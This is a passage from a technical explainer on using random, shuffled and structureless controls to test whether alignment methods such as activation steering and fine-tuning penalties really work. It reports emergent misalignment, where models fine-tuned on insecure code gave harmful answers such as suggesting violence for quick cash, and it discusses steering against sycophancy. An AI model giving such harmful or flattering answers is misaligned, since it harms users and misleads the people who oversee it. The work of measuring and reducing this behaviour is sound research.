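# Random, shuffled and structureless controls for alignment methods: do the gains survive?

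## What a random or structureless control can show

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, for instance by refusing dangerous requests or not flattering its users. Papers that propose such a method usually compare the treated model with the untreated one. A structureless control is a stricter comparison, in which researchers replace the method's meaningful content with noise, keep its form, strength and resource use the same, and measure how much of the improvement this version still produces. Medicine uses placebos for the same reason, because a patient can get better after taking a pill even if the drug in it did nothing.

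### Basic vocabulary

A language model takes in text as tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Each list is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Some directions correspond to something a person would recognise. For example, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with one that affects how often a model declines to answer.

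Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In a common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the researcher collects pairs of examples, one that shows a trait and one that does not, and averages the differences between their activations. To make a model less sycophantic, the researcher might pair answers that correct a mistaken user with answers that agree with them. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) write the steering step as h′ = h + c·v, where h is the original list of activations, v is the averaged difference scaled to length one, and c is the strength.

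Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions with their answers. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. A regularizer is a penalty added to the loss to limit how much some property of the model changes. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, minimise L = L_CE + λ·L_F. The first term is the ordinary error in predicting the next token. The second adds up the squared changes in the scores that the model gives to a few words typical of refusals ("I", "cannot", "can't"), and λ sets the weight of this penalty. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) similarly penalises movement of the activations along a direction associated with safety.

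An auxiliary loss also adds a term, but this one gives the model a second task. For example, a customer-service model might have to predict whether a reviewer would flag each of its replies. Reinforcement learning gives each finished response a numerical reward, such as 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one, and makes high-scoring responses more common. It doesn't need a target text.

Several of the methods tested against noise are meant to prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain,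 and is more than a loss of capability, so a model trained on bad medical advice does not meet the definition just by giving more of it.

### Three comparisons

A paper can compare its method with no intervention, with a version that lacks one component, or with a structureless copy.

Comparing a method with no intervention shows little more than whether the model would have done as well untreated. The measured gain still includes any effects of what came with the method, such as a longer prompt, extra training or perturbing the activations at all.

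An ablation removes one component of a method to show whether the rest was producing the gain. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a new idea introduced together with a well-tuned baseline, where an ablation reveals that the baseline supplies 90% of the gain. Ablations are less good at showing why a component works. Removing Bach and Tran's penalty from the loss removes both its focus on refusal words and its pull against the main loss, so the ablation can't show which one mattered. Where the penalty is the whole method, the ablation is the same as the no-intervention comparison. Ablating parts of the network, rather than parts of the method, can also understate what the missing component did. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust when one is removed, so the behaviour partly survives.

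A structureless control keeps a method's component but removes its content. For example, a penalty still applies at the same strength, but to randomly chosen words. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) requires a method to beat first the untreated baseline and then a placebo of the same form. İşcan tested small code models on programming tasks they had previously failed, with four attempts per task. Models trained on information about past errors passed the public tests on 8 tasks. The untreated models also passed on 8, and models trained on a placebo, in which the errors came from the wrong tasks, passed on 10. Without the untreated baseline and the placebo, the first result would have looked like successful self-repair.

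An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are bad after fine-tuning. A penalty brings this down to 15%, a measured gain of 25 percentage points. A random copy of the penalty brings it down to 22%, a gain of 18. The content-specific gain is what remains after subtraction, 25 − 18 = 7 points. The other 18 would have come from a penalty on nothing in particular. Now let the random copy do nothing, or do harm:

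| Invented case | No penalty | Real penalty | Random copy | Measured gain | Copy's gain | Content-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy helps | 40% | 15% | 22% | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Copy does nothing | 40% | 15% | 40% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Copy does harm | 40% | 15% | 48% | 25 | −8 | 33 |

A paper that reported only the first two percentages would have the same headline in all three cases.

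Experiments have produced each result in the table. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model in a way that made 27.7% of its answers misaligned. Blocking a small set of directions in the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced that rate to 0.0%. Blocking an equally large random set changed nothing, so the whole gain is content-specific. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, random directions also produced no clear change, though that control was run only once.

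*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers generated stories towards or away from social events, gives an example of a harmful control. At one strength, a random direction lowered the social score by 6.58 points compared with no steering. The real direction, pushed towards social events, scored 23.70 points above the random one, but only about 17 above no steering. The 23.70-point difference measures what the direction's content contributes, while the 17-point gain is what a user would see. Almost any method looks good next to a control that badly damages the model, so a large content-specific gain over a harmful control deserves some suspicion. The control here was also a single random direction, and another might have done less damage.

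Luo and colleagues found that noise accounted for part of a steering effect. They steered Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with a CAA vector against sycophancy, and its preference for the right answer rose by 4.23 units. They then tried 320 random directions, each at a strength that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. These raised the preference by 1.12 units on average, or 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect, which leaves 73.5% as content-specific. The 320 results also form a null distribution, the range of outcomes that noise alone produces, and none of them reached 4.23.

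### How an intervention without content can help

A random or structureless control can produce a gain in at least five ways, and several can apply at once: it can disturb the model generally, slow its learning, shift its answer threshold, or draw out an ability it already had, or the gain can be a chance result selected from many runs.

The simplest explanation a random control can reveal is general disturbance. If a behaviour depends on activations staying within a narrow range, almost any large enough push will end it, and the model will fall back on some default. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares a direction for switching a model between Chinese and English with random directions of equal length. The random directions usually had much weaker effects, but they made some larger Qwen models drift substantially towards English. Someone who only counted English answers would have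 attributed that drift to the language direction.

Slower learning matters most for penalties during fine-tuning. Any penalty competes with the main loss, so the model may learn less per step, and models learn emergent misalignment late. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment yet. Across the runs that did become misaligned, stopping before misalignment appeared kept 93% of the task performance on average. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Anything that slows learning can therefore look like a safety method. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) checks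 for this by measuring whether a regularizer stops the model from learning harmless tasks.

A similar effect may explain one of Bach and Tran's results. Safety also improved when they applied their penalty to randomly chosen tokens. They suggest that keeping any tokens' scores near their original values helps preserve the original model, but they say the mechanism is uncertain.

A shifted threshold is easy to mistake for better judgement. Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates sensitivity (how well someone tells two kinds of case apart) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before saying yes). In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that were almost equally accurate (0.65 and 0.64) at deciding when to use a software tool, although one hardly ever used it and the other used it most of the time. Distilling models from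 their own steered copies moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose or fell depending on whether the model had started out too cautious or too ready to act.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Accuracy reached 97.3%, but the same injection pushed the model just as far towards "yes" on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The vectors had content, but it was unrelated to the questions. Pure noise does not always have this effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a similar study, random vectors of the same length hardly moved the answers towards "yes".

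Sometimes a model already has an ability, and a simple intervention is enough to make the model use it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) trained one constant vector to improve the detection of injected concepts. Detection rose by 74.7%, with no false alarms on concepts absent from the training. The vector was trained, so it is not noise, but it is the same on every trial and so cannot carry information about which concept is present. The study concludes that the vector mainly made the model report more assertively and did not change the underlying mechanism. Random rewards that raise mathematics scores may be a related case.

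Chance selection needs no effect on the model at all. If each of 20 useless vectors has an independent 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper repeats the trick on a language model with random weights: a search through its activations, without correction for the number of comparisons, turned up significant correlations with the sentiment of film reviews. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, can also look interpretable on random networks.)

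Selecting among training runs or test questions can also make a method look better than it is. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve open models became significantly misaligned under one random seed but not the other, so someone who ran one seed with a penalty and one without could see the misalignment disappear even if the penalty had no effect. In the original work on emergent misalignment, eight questions selected afterwards gave a misalignment rate of 20%, against 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance. A fair comparison allows the random control as many tries as the method had.

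### Reading a failure and a pass

A method that does no better than its random copy may still be worth using. In the first row of the invented table, the penalty cuts bad answers from 40% to 15%, and whoever deploys the model gets the full 25-point reduction. Bach and Tran's penalty cut harmful responses in one Llama-2 setting from 23.7% to 2.9%, and that reduction is real despite the finding about random tokens. The finding does weaken the explanation that the safety gain depends on refusal words in particular, and it suggests looking for a simpler way to restrain the model.

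A tie with the control also does not prove that the content has no effect. İşcan explicitly declines to treat the 8, 8 and 10 solved tasks as evidence of equivalence, which the experiment did not test. Subtracting the control's effect assumes that the effects of noise and content add up, which they cannot do near a floor. If a random copy already reduces bad answers to 2%, the content can reduce them by at most 2 more points. A placebo can also include part of the real treatment. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) discusses a placebo that labelled researchers as AI users by a rule tied to how much they published. The real users also published a lot, so they were over-represented in the placebo group by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. Such a placebo can produce a curve close to the real one even when the real association is large.

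Beating a random control has limits too, mainly that it doesn't show whether researchers have correctly described what they found. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), CAA vectors had an average effect of 0.124, against 0.001 for random vectors of equal length. The paper concludes that the direction matters, but adds that it need not be the model's only internal representation of the behaviour. Nadaf's intervention beat its random control as clearly as possible, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was teaching. The blocked directions might carry a "persona", as the paper argues, or the model might need them to learn from that data at all.

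Researchers can likewise credit an effect to the wrong property of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that misaligned models seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared after controlling for response length.

Luo and colleagues tested whether steering vectors do what their label says. The vectors were supposed to make models stick to the truth when a user is wrong, so they wrote each of 64 facts into two prompts, one with a mistaken user and one with a user who was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. The vector raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like a tendency to contradict people than like honesty.

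*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice answers. After the effect of random vectors was subtracted, the standardized effect of steering averaged 4.94 with the original assignment of letters to answers and zero with the letters reversed. The steering vector had a larger effect than random vectors under the original assignment, but much of what it encoded was apparently the answer's letter.

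## Random directions of equal strength: how the comparison is built

A random-direction control repeats a steering experiment with an arrow that points nowhere in particular. Suppose a researcher adds a vector against sycophancy at one layer of a model, at every token after the prompt. The control then goes as follows:

1. Draw d numbers independently from a normal distribution, where d is the number of activations per token.
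2. Divide the list by its own length, which leaves a direction of length one.
3. Multiply it by a strength that matches the real vector's.
4. Add the result at the same layer and the same tokens, on the same prompts.
5. Score the answers in the same way.
6. Start again with a new draw.

Drawing each vector's components from a normal distribution favours no direction. Drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1 would make the vectors point more often towards the corners of a cube.

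*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used this method when testing whether models can report where in a text someone has injected a concept. It replaced h with h + α‖h‖u, where h is the activation vector at one position, ‖h‖ is its length and u is the random direction, so the length of the added vector was always the same fraction of ‖h‖. It drew 600 directions, used each one on every prompt and at all ten positions, and discarded none because of its result. With these random directions, Qwen named the right position in 0.84% of trials, Llama in 6.71% and Gemma in 0%, all far below their accuracy with real concepts.

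*What Does Activation Steering Control?* likewise holds each random vector fixed across all questions, templates and answer formats. If a researcher drew a new direction for every question, the effects would partly cancel in the average, and the control would look more harmless than any single random vector is. The real vector is a single direction, so its effect isn't averaged over directions in this way.

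### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine between two unit vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To find the typical cosine between a random unit vector u and a fixed unit vector v, we can rotate the axes so that v lies along the first one. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. The rotation doesn't affect the distribution of u, because u is equally likely to point in any direction.

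The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The average of u₁ is zero, because u and −u are equally likely. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. For d = 5,120 this is 0.014, so the angle is typically within a degree of 90°.

Measurements agree with the formula. Luo and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.0141 in Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 activations per token. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* gives ±0.02 for Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full distribution of the angle θ. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which concentrates around 90° and approaches a normal curve as d grows. In 5,120 dimensions, a cosine beyond ±0.1 would occur about once in a trillion draws.

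The random-direction control compares a steering vector with directions that are almost unrelated to it. Beating all of them doesn't show that the vector would beat moderately similar directions, which can have much of its effect. In the sycophancy audit by Luo and colleagues, vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the CAA vector had 73% of its effect on average.

For a small push of strength c along a random direction u, a behaviour score s changes by about c·(u·∇s), where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. A push along −u, which is equally likely to be drawn, changes the score by the opposite amount, so the average change across random directions should be close to zero. If it clearly isn't, as with the 1.12 units in the sycophancy audit, the small-push approximation has failed and the model is reacting to being pushed, regardless of direction.

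### Which random directions to draw

A random draw is called isotropic if every direction is equally likely. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so most of an isotropic vector's length lies along directions that the model barely uses. This may make the vector too easy to beat as a control.

One remedy is to draw only from the main activation subspace. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and Luo and colleagues drew random mixtures of the top eight. This raised the standard deviation of the cosine with the CAA vector from 0.014 to 0.338. In eight dimensions the formula gives 1/√8 = 0.354 for a vector entirely inside the subspace, so the CAA vector must have been mostly inside it. One draw in twenty had a cosine above 0.57. Outperforming these controls is harder for a real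 vector, partly because some of them point partly in the same direction.

Covariance-matched draws are a softer version of the same idea. The researcher measures the covariance of the activations, then draws random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance. The spread of their cosine with a direction v is roughly the square root of the share of activation variance that lies along v. If 4% of the variance lies along v, the spread is about 0.2, whatever d is.

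The choice of family for the random directions has already changed one finding. Earlier work had replaced GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximations of them. This changed the model's predictions much more than an isotropic random displacement of the same length did, which looked like a defect of the autoencoders. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison using the difference between two covariance-matched random activations as the random direction. These directions disturbed GPT-2 more than isotropic ones of equal length, and the autoencoder errors no longer looked abnormal by comparison, although the match varied by layer. They also found a flaw in an older covariance-based control, which pointed from the current activation towards a random one. Moving in that direction partly erases the current activation, which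 does a lot of damage by itself.

Covariance matching can fail when a few activations are very large. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a single activation that accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and another that accounts for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly every covariance-matched draw lines up with the model's dominant activation, and so with every other draw. The 95th percentile of the cosine between directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, which has no such outlier. No real direction can stand out against the Qwen and Llama controls. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before computing anything fixes this.

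Standardizing does not help where the activations really occupy few dimensions. At the token where OLMo-3's refusal is determined, Reblitz-Richardson estimates that the variance is concentrated in effectively 14.7 dimensions. A three-dimensional subspace there captures about √(3/14.7) = 45% of a typical vector's length, compared with under 3% if the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. On a test of belonging to the "moral" subspace, directions already known to carry moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, 0.557. Since these known directions fail the test, another direction's failure at that token is not evidence that it lacks moral content.

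Even when covariance matching works well, it keeps only part of the data's structure. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compares it with shuffling each coordinate separately. Covariance matching keeps the relations between coordinates but gives each one a normal distribution, while shuffling keeps each coordinate's original distribution but destroys the relations between them. A result that beats one control may reflect only what the other preserves, so both are worth running.

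### Random subspaces and how much the model uses them

Some methods delete the part of the activations that lies along k chosen directions, rather than adding a component. The natural control deletes a random k-dimensional subspace instead. To build it, a researcher fills a d-by-k matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and makes its columns perpendicular to each other, usually by QR decomposition.

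The argument about cosines also shows that a random subspace contains little of an activation vector. Each random direction contains on average 1/d of the vector's squared length (its energy), so k perpendicular ones contain k/d. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) gives the same rule for length instead of energy, as √(K/P) for K directions in P dimensions. With k = 4 and d = 5,120, the random subspace contains on average 0.08% of the energy, so deleting it barely changes the vector.

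Directions learned from data usually account for far more of the variance in representations than random directions do. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in each of five sets of representations. Random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%, and none of the 500 draws accounted for as much variance as the learned direction in any of the five sets.

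Matching subspaces only by rank is therefore a weak control for deletions. In Nadaf's experiment, the blocked subspace may have beaten the random one because it carries a persona, or only because the model uses it more heavily. Nadaf points this out but did not run the control that would separate the two explanations.

That control would delete random directions that carry as much energy as the real ones. One way to build such a direction is to take a random high-energy direction a and a random low-energy direction b, both perpendicular to the real subspace, and mix them as cos φ·a + sin φ·b, adjusting φ until the energy matches. If deleting these directions also prevented misalignment, the persona explanation would be in doubt. If deleting them had no effect, the explanation would be much stronger than it is now.

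Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, recommends at least measuring the mismatch in edit size. Erasing a direction v from activations h removes an amount |h·v|, which differs between directions even if they all have length one. Eftekharizadeh reports the size of every edit for the real direction and its controls. In the only model where the real direction passed the paper's test, the edits were unequal in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

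### Matching the dose

When a researcher adds a vector to a model, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length. This rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would have worked. But two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts, because later layers amplify some directions and do not respond to others.

A better measure of disturbance compares the model's predictions before and after the push. If p(x) is the probability of next token x without steering and q(x) the probability with it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. A quantity that has its minimum at zero push has no slope there, so for small pushes the squared term dominates:

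KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

Here c is the length of the push, v is its direction, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to a push in each direction. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for pushes at intermediate layers. They write F as JᵀHJ, where J describes how the final layer's activations respond to the push and H describes how the predicted probabilities respond to those activations. According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), the formula's value equals half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. The value is therefore zero for a push that raises every token's score by the same amount.

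Directions differ substantially. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, F effectively covers only 2% to 17% of the available dimensions, depending on the layer. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it covers less than 0.2%, or about eight of 4,096 dimensions.

In an invented example, the two ways of matching give opposite verdicts:

| | Real vector | Random direction |
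|---|---|---|
| Gain in behaviour score per unit of length | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| vᵀFv | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| KL divergence at length 1 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| **Gain at length 1** | **2.0** | **0.8** |
| Length that gives a KL divergence of 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| **Gain at a KL divergence of 0.10** | **2.0** | **3.2** |

At equal length, the real vector easily outperforms the random direction. But the random direction hardly disturbs the model at that length, and it does better than the real vector when both disturb the model equally. Matching by length can also cause the opposite error. If the columns were swapped, it would lead us to reject a precise steering vector because it hardly disturbs the model at the matched length.

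To match KL divergence, Luo and colleagues took neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy and adjusted the length of each direction until the divergence over 16 tokens fell between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at any sycophancy scores. Neutral prompts are important because on prompts about the behaviour itself, some of the divergence is the intended effect, so matching on those prompts would penalise the real vector for working. Wang and colleagues solve the same problem by leaving out the tokens that the steering is supposed to affect and comparing the probabilities of the rest.

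KL matching has its own weaknesses. The match holds only for the prompts and number of tokens on which the researcher made it. A direction with very little effect on the output may have to be made so long that the small-push formula no longer applies, and Lee and Heimersheim observed that divergence often stays low at first and then climbs. Some directions cannot reach the target. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, matching succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted controls. KL matching is still the better default for steering, and a paper that has the KL-matched lengths can also report the length-matched comparison with little extra work.

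### How many draws

Suppose the real vector were no better than the B random ones. Its score would then be equally likely to take any rank among all B + 1 scores, and the chance that at most b random directions do as well or better would be

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

This is the Monte Carlo p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that b/B, which many people would use instead, is wrong. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, a useless vector would count as significant under b/B in 2 cases out of 21 (9.5%). b/B can also be exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. If a geneticist tested 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the extra 1 counts the real result as one of the draws.

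The p-value here is best understood as a rank, because nobody believes that a CAA vector is a random direction. It measures how often a direction from the chosen family does at least as well at the same strength.

The number of draws limits how small p can be. A paper that tests against several families also needs to correct for having several chances of success. With three p-values, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. The table assumes the best case, in which no random direction matches the real one.

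| Draws per family | Smallest p, one family | Smallest p, three families | Strongest possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | The vector beat one particular arrow |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | Not significant, but shows roughly how much draws vary |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 | 5% level against one family |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 | 1% level against one family, 5% against three |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 | 1% level against three |

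Luo and colleagues ran into this limit. Their first screen used 100 draws per family, too few to reach the 1% level with three families whatever the data, so they moved to 320. Holm's correction was arguably stricter than they needed, because they required the vector to beat all three families. A vector that is truly no better than one of the families would still have to pass the test against that family. The correction is essential when beating any one family would count as success.

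A small number of draws can still be useful. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used five, and its main average of 4.94 ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which draw it subtracted. A gap that large is convincing without a p-value, unless random directions occasionally have extreme effects that five draws would miss. *PRISM* (2026), on steering models that use software tools, describes its three random directions as "concrete comparators" and not as a null distribution, which seems right. *How Far Can You Steer?* compares each vector with the 97.5th percentile of 20 draws and calls the result descriptive, because 20 draws are too few to estimate such an extreme percentile precisely.

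Rejecting a claim also takes fewer random draws than supporting one. If half of 20 random vectors do as well as the chosen one, testing another 300 is very unlikely to change the conclusion. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays and compared the chosen vectors with 20 random ones. For one model, CheXOne, all the chosen vectors fell within or near the random range.

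### Draws are not training seeds

Papers use "seed" to mean either a new draw of random directions or a new training run. In the introspection study, each of three seeds produced a batch of 200 new directions. In Nadaf's fine-tuning experiment, the three seeds were three training runs with the same random subspace. Those runs show how much the result varies between training runs, but not whether another random subspace would have behaved differently.

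If σ²(draw) is the variance due to the choice of subspace and σ²(train) the variance due to training, the average over n runs with a single subspace has variance σ²(draw) + σ²(train)/n, so extra runs reduce only the second term. If each run uses a new subspace and a new training seed, the variance is (σ²(draw) + σ²(train))/n, and extra runs reduce both terms. A lab that can do only a few fine-tuning runs should therefore redraw the subspace for every run. With nineteen such runs and one run of the real method, the real method must beat all nineteen to reach p = 0.05.

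Using many prompts or settings also does not replace drawing many random directions. *DV-Lens* (2026) edited model weights in 3,024 combinations of model, location and edit size, and paired each with one random edit of equal size. The real edits succeeded 30.82% of the time on average and the random ones 3.13%, but the paper notes that this difference does not measure how much the random result would vary between draws. The introspection study ran 180,000 trials per model, but its sample size for how random directions behave is 600.

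## Shuffled labels: what shuffling removes and what it leaves

A random direction has no connection to the examples used to build the real vector. In a shuffled-label control, researchers keep the same examples, activations and arithmetic but assign the labels at random. If the method works just as well with shuffled labels, its gain probably doesn't depend on correct labels.

### How to shuffle

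A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. As a control, they shuffle the labels among the examples, then train and score a new probe in the same way. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) does this for probes that diagnose dementia from brain recordings. One probe distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with a score of 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hundred probes trained on shuffled diagnoses averaged 0.503. Another probe scored 0.670 at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, but its shuffled versions varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.106 around a mean of 0.517) that nine in a hundred did at least as well.

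For a difference of means, the researcher pools the positive and negative examples, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's.

CAA vectors come from pairs, typically one question with two answers. Dealing out all the examples at random would break up the pairs, and differences between questions would get into the vector. So the researcher swaps labels only within pairs. Swapping the members of pair i turns their difference dᵢ into −dᵢ, and one coin toss per pair is enough:

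v = (1/n) · Σ εᵢdᵢ

Here n is the number of pairs and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *How Far Can You Steer?* also uses this sign randomization to build its shuffled-label directions.

### What makes the p-value valid

The formula (1 + b)/(B + 1) works only if the real result is equally likely to take any rank when the null hypothesis is true. With shuffled labels, this holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling leaves their joint distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. With sign flips, it is enough that the differences are independent and symmetric around zero, so that dᵢ is as likely as −dᵢ (*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, 2019).

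This assumption is demanding for steering vectors because it requires that nothing else consistently separates the two members of a pair. In the anti-sycophancy data of Luo and colleagues, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Every difference therefore contains "No" minus "Yes", whether or not it also contains honesty. Sign flips disrupt both, so a vector could beat its shuffled copies just because it contains "No". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a task about whether two sentences contradict each other. The models succeeded on contradictions almost exactly when they output the label "contradiction", so the difference between successes and failures mostly captured a preference for that label. The paper suggests, among other remedies, balancing the labels among successes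 and failures before subtracting.

Labels should be shuffled in units that are independent of each other. The dementia study had many recording segments per person, so for its main probes it shuffled diagnoses between people and gave all of a person's segments the same shuffled diagnosis. Shuffling segments separately would have given a null distribution that was too narrow. Likewise, if a steering dataset has five paraphrases of each question, the signs of all five should flip together. Nadaf flips signs by cluster to test whether an average difference in behaviour is zero, which requires no new steering vectors.

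Balanced shuffles mislabel exactly half of each group so that no control resembles the real labelling, but allowing only these shuffles makes the usual p-value invalid. *Exact testing with random permutations* explains that the allowed shuffles must form a mathematical group, which means they must include leaving the labels alone, and applying any two in succession must give another allowed shuffle. Balanced shuffles meet neither condition. According to *Monte Carlo testing* (2026), there can be a substantial chance that every balanced shuffle scores below the real labelling even when the treatment does nothing. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) constructs some valid tests that don't require a mathematical group, but they need a different calculation.

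### The audit of an anti-sycophancy vector

The most detailed test of a steering vector against its own shuffled copies is the August 2026 audit by Luo and colleagues, who steered layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and scored 128 questions. Before looking at the results, they decided that the vector had to beat the isotropic and principal-component directions described earlier, as well as sign-randomized ones, all at the same KL divergence. Each comparison had to be significant at the 1% level after Holm's correction. The average effect to beat was 4.23.

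| Control (320 draws each) | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real vector | Corrected p | Spread of cosine with real vector | Draws with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.841 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.115 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Four exceedances give p = 5/321 = 0.0156, which missed the threshold. Two would have been few enough to pass.

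The vector also had to pass a test on the questions where it did worst, since a good average can hide serious damage to a few answers. The test statistic was the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, which was −1.5. The corrected p-values, in the order of the table, were 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. The first means that about 97% of isotropic directions did at least as well on their own worst questions.

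The direction clearly matters, since adding the opposite vector changed the score by −3.90. But the result did not carry over well to new material. In a repeat with 1,024 new questions and three models, only Qwen's preference for the right answer shifted reliably in the intended direction. No model's accuracy improved reliably, and none passed the full set of tests. Three human raters also judged free-text answers about 64 facts. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact to a mistaken user 17 percentage points more often, but the increase for Qwen was under 2 points.

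Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls, with 512 test items and 999 draws per family, because failing a test means little if no vector can pass it. A vector for continuing English text in French passed both the average and the worst-case test in Qwen and in DeepSeek. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes survived a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from exchangeability (Γ = 1.10, conventionally odds of up to 1.1 to 1 in favour of one sign). The smallest real benefit the worst-case test can detect is also unknown, because the calibration with artificial vectors covered only the average test.

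### Why a shuffled direction can resemble the real one

All four sign-randomized directions that beat the real vector were close to it, with cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it after the audit, when they rebuilt every direction from the saved random seed.

Let u be the real vector scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. The shuffled vector's component along u is (1/n)·Σ εᵢpᵢ. Because the signs are independent, this has mean zero and a standard deviation of rms(p)/√n, where rms (root mean square) is the square root of the average square. The same reasoning gives the length of the whole shuffled vector as about rms(‖d‖)/√n. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so √n cancels:

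spread of the cosine ≈ A = rms(p) / rms(‖d‖)

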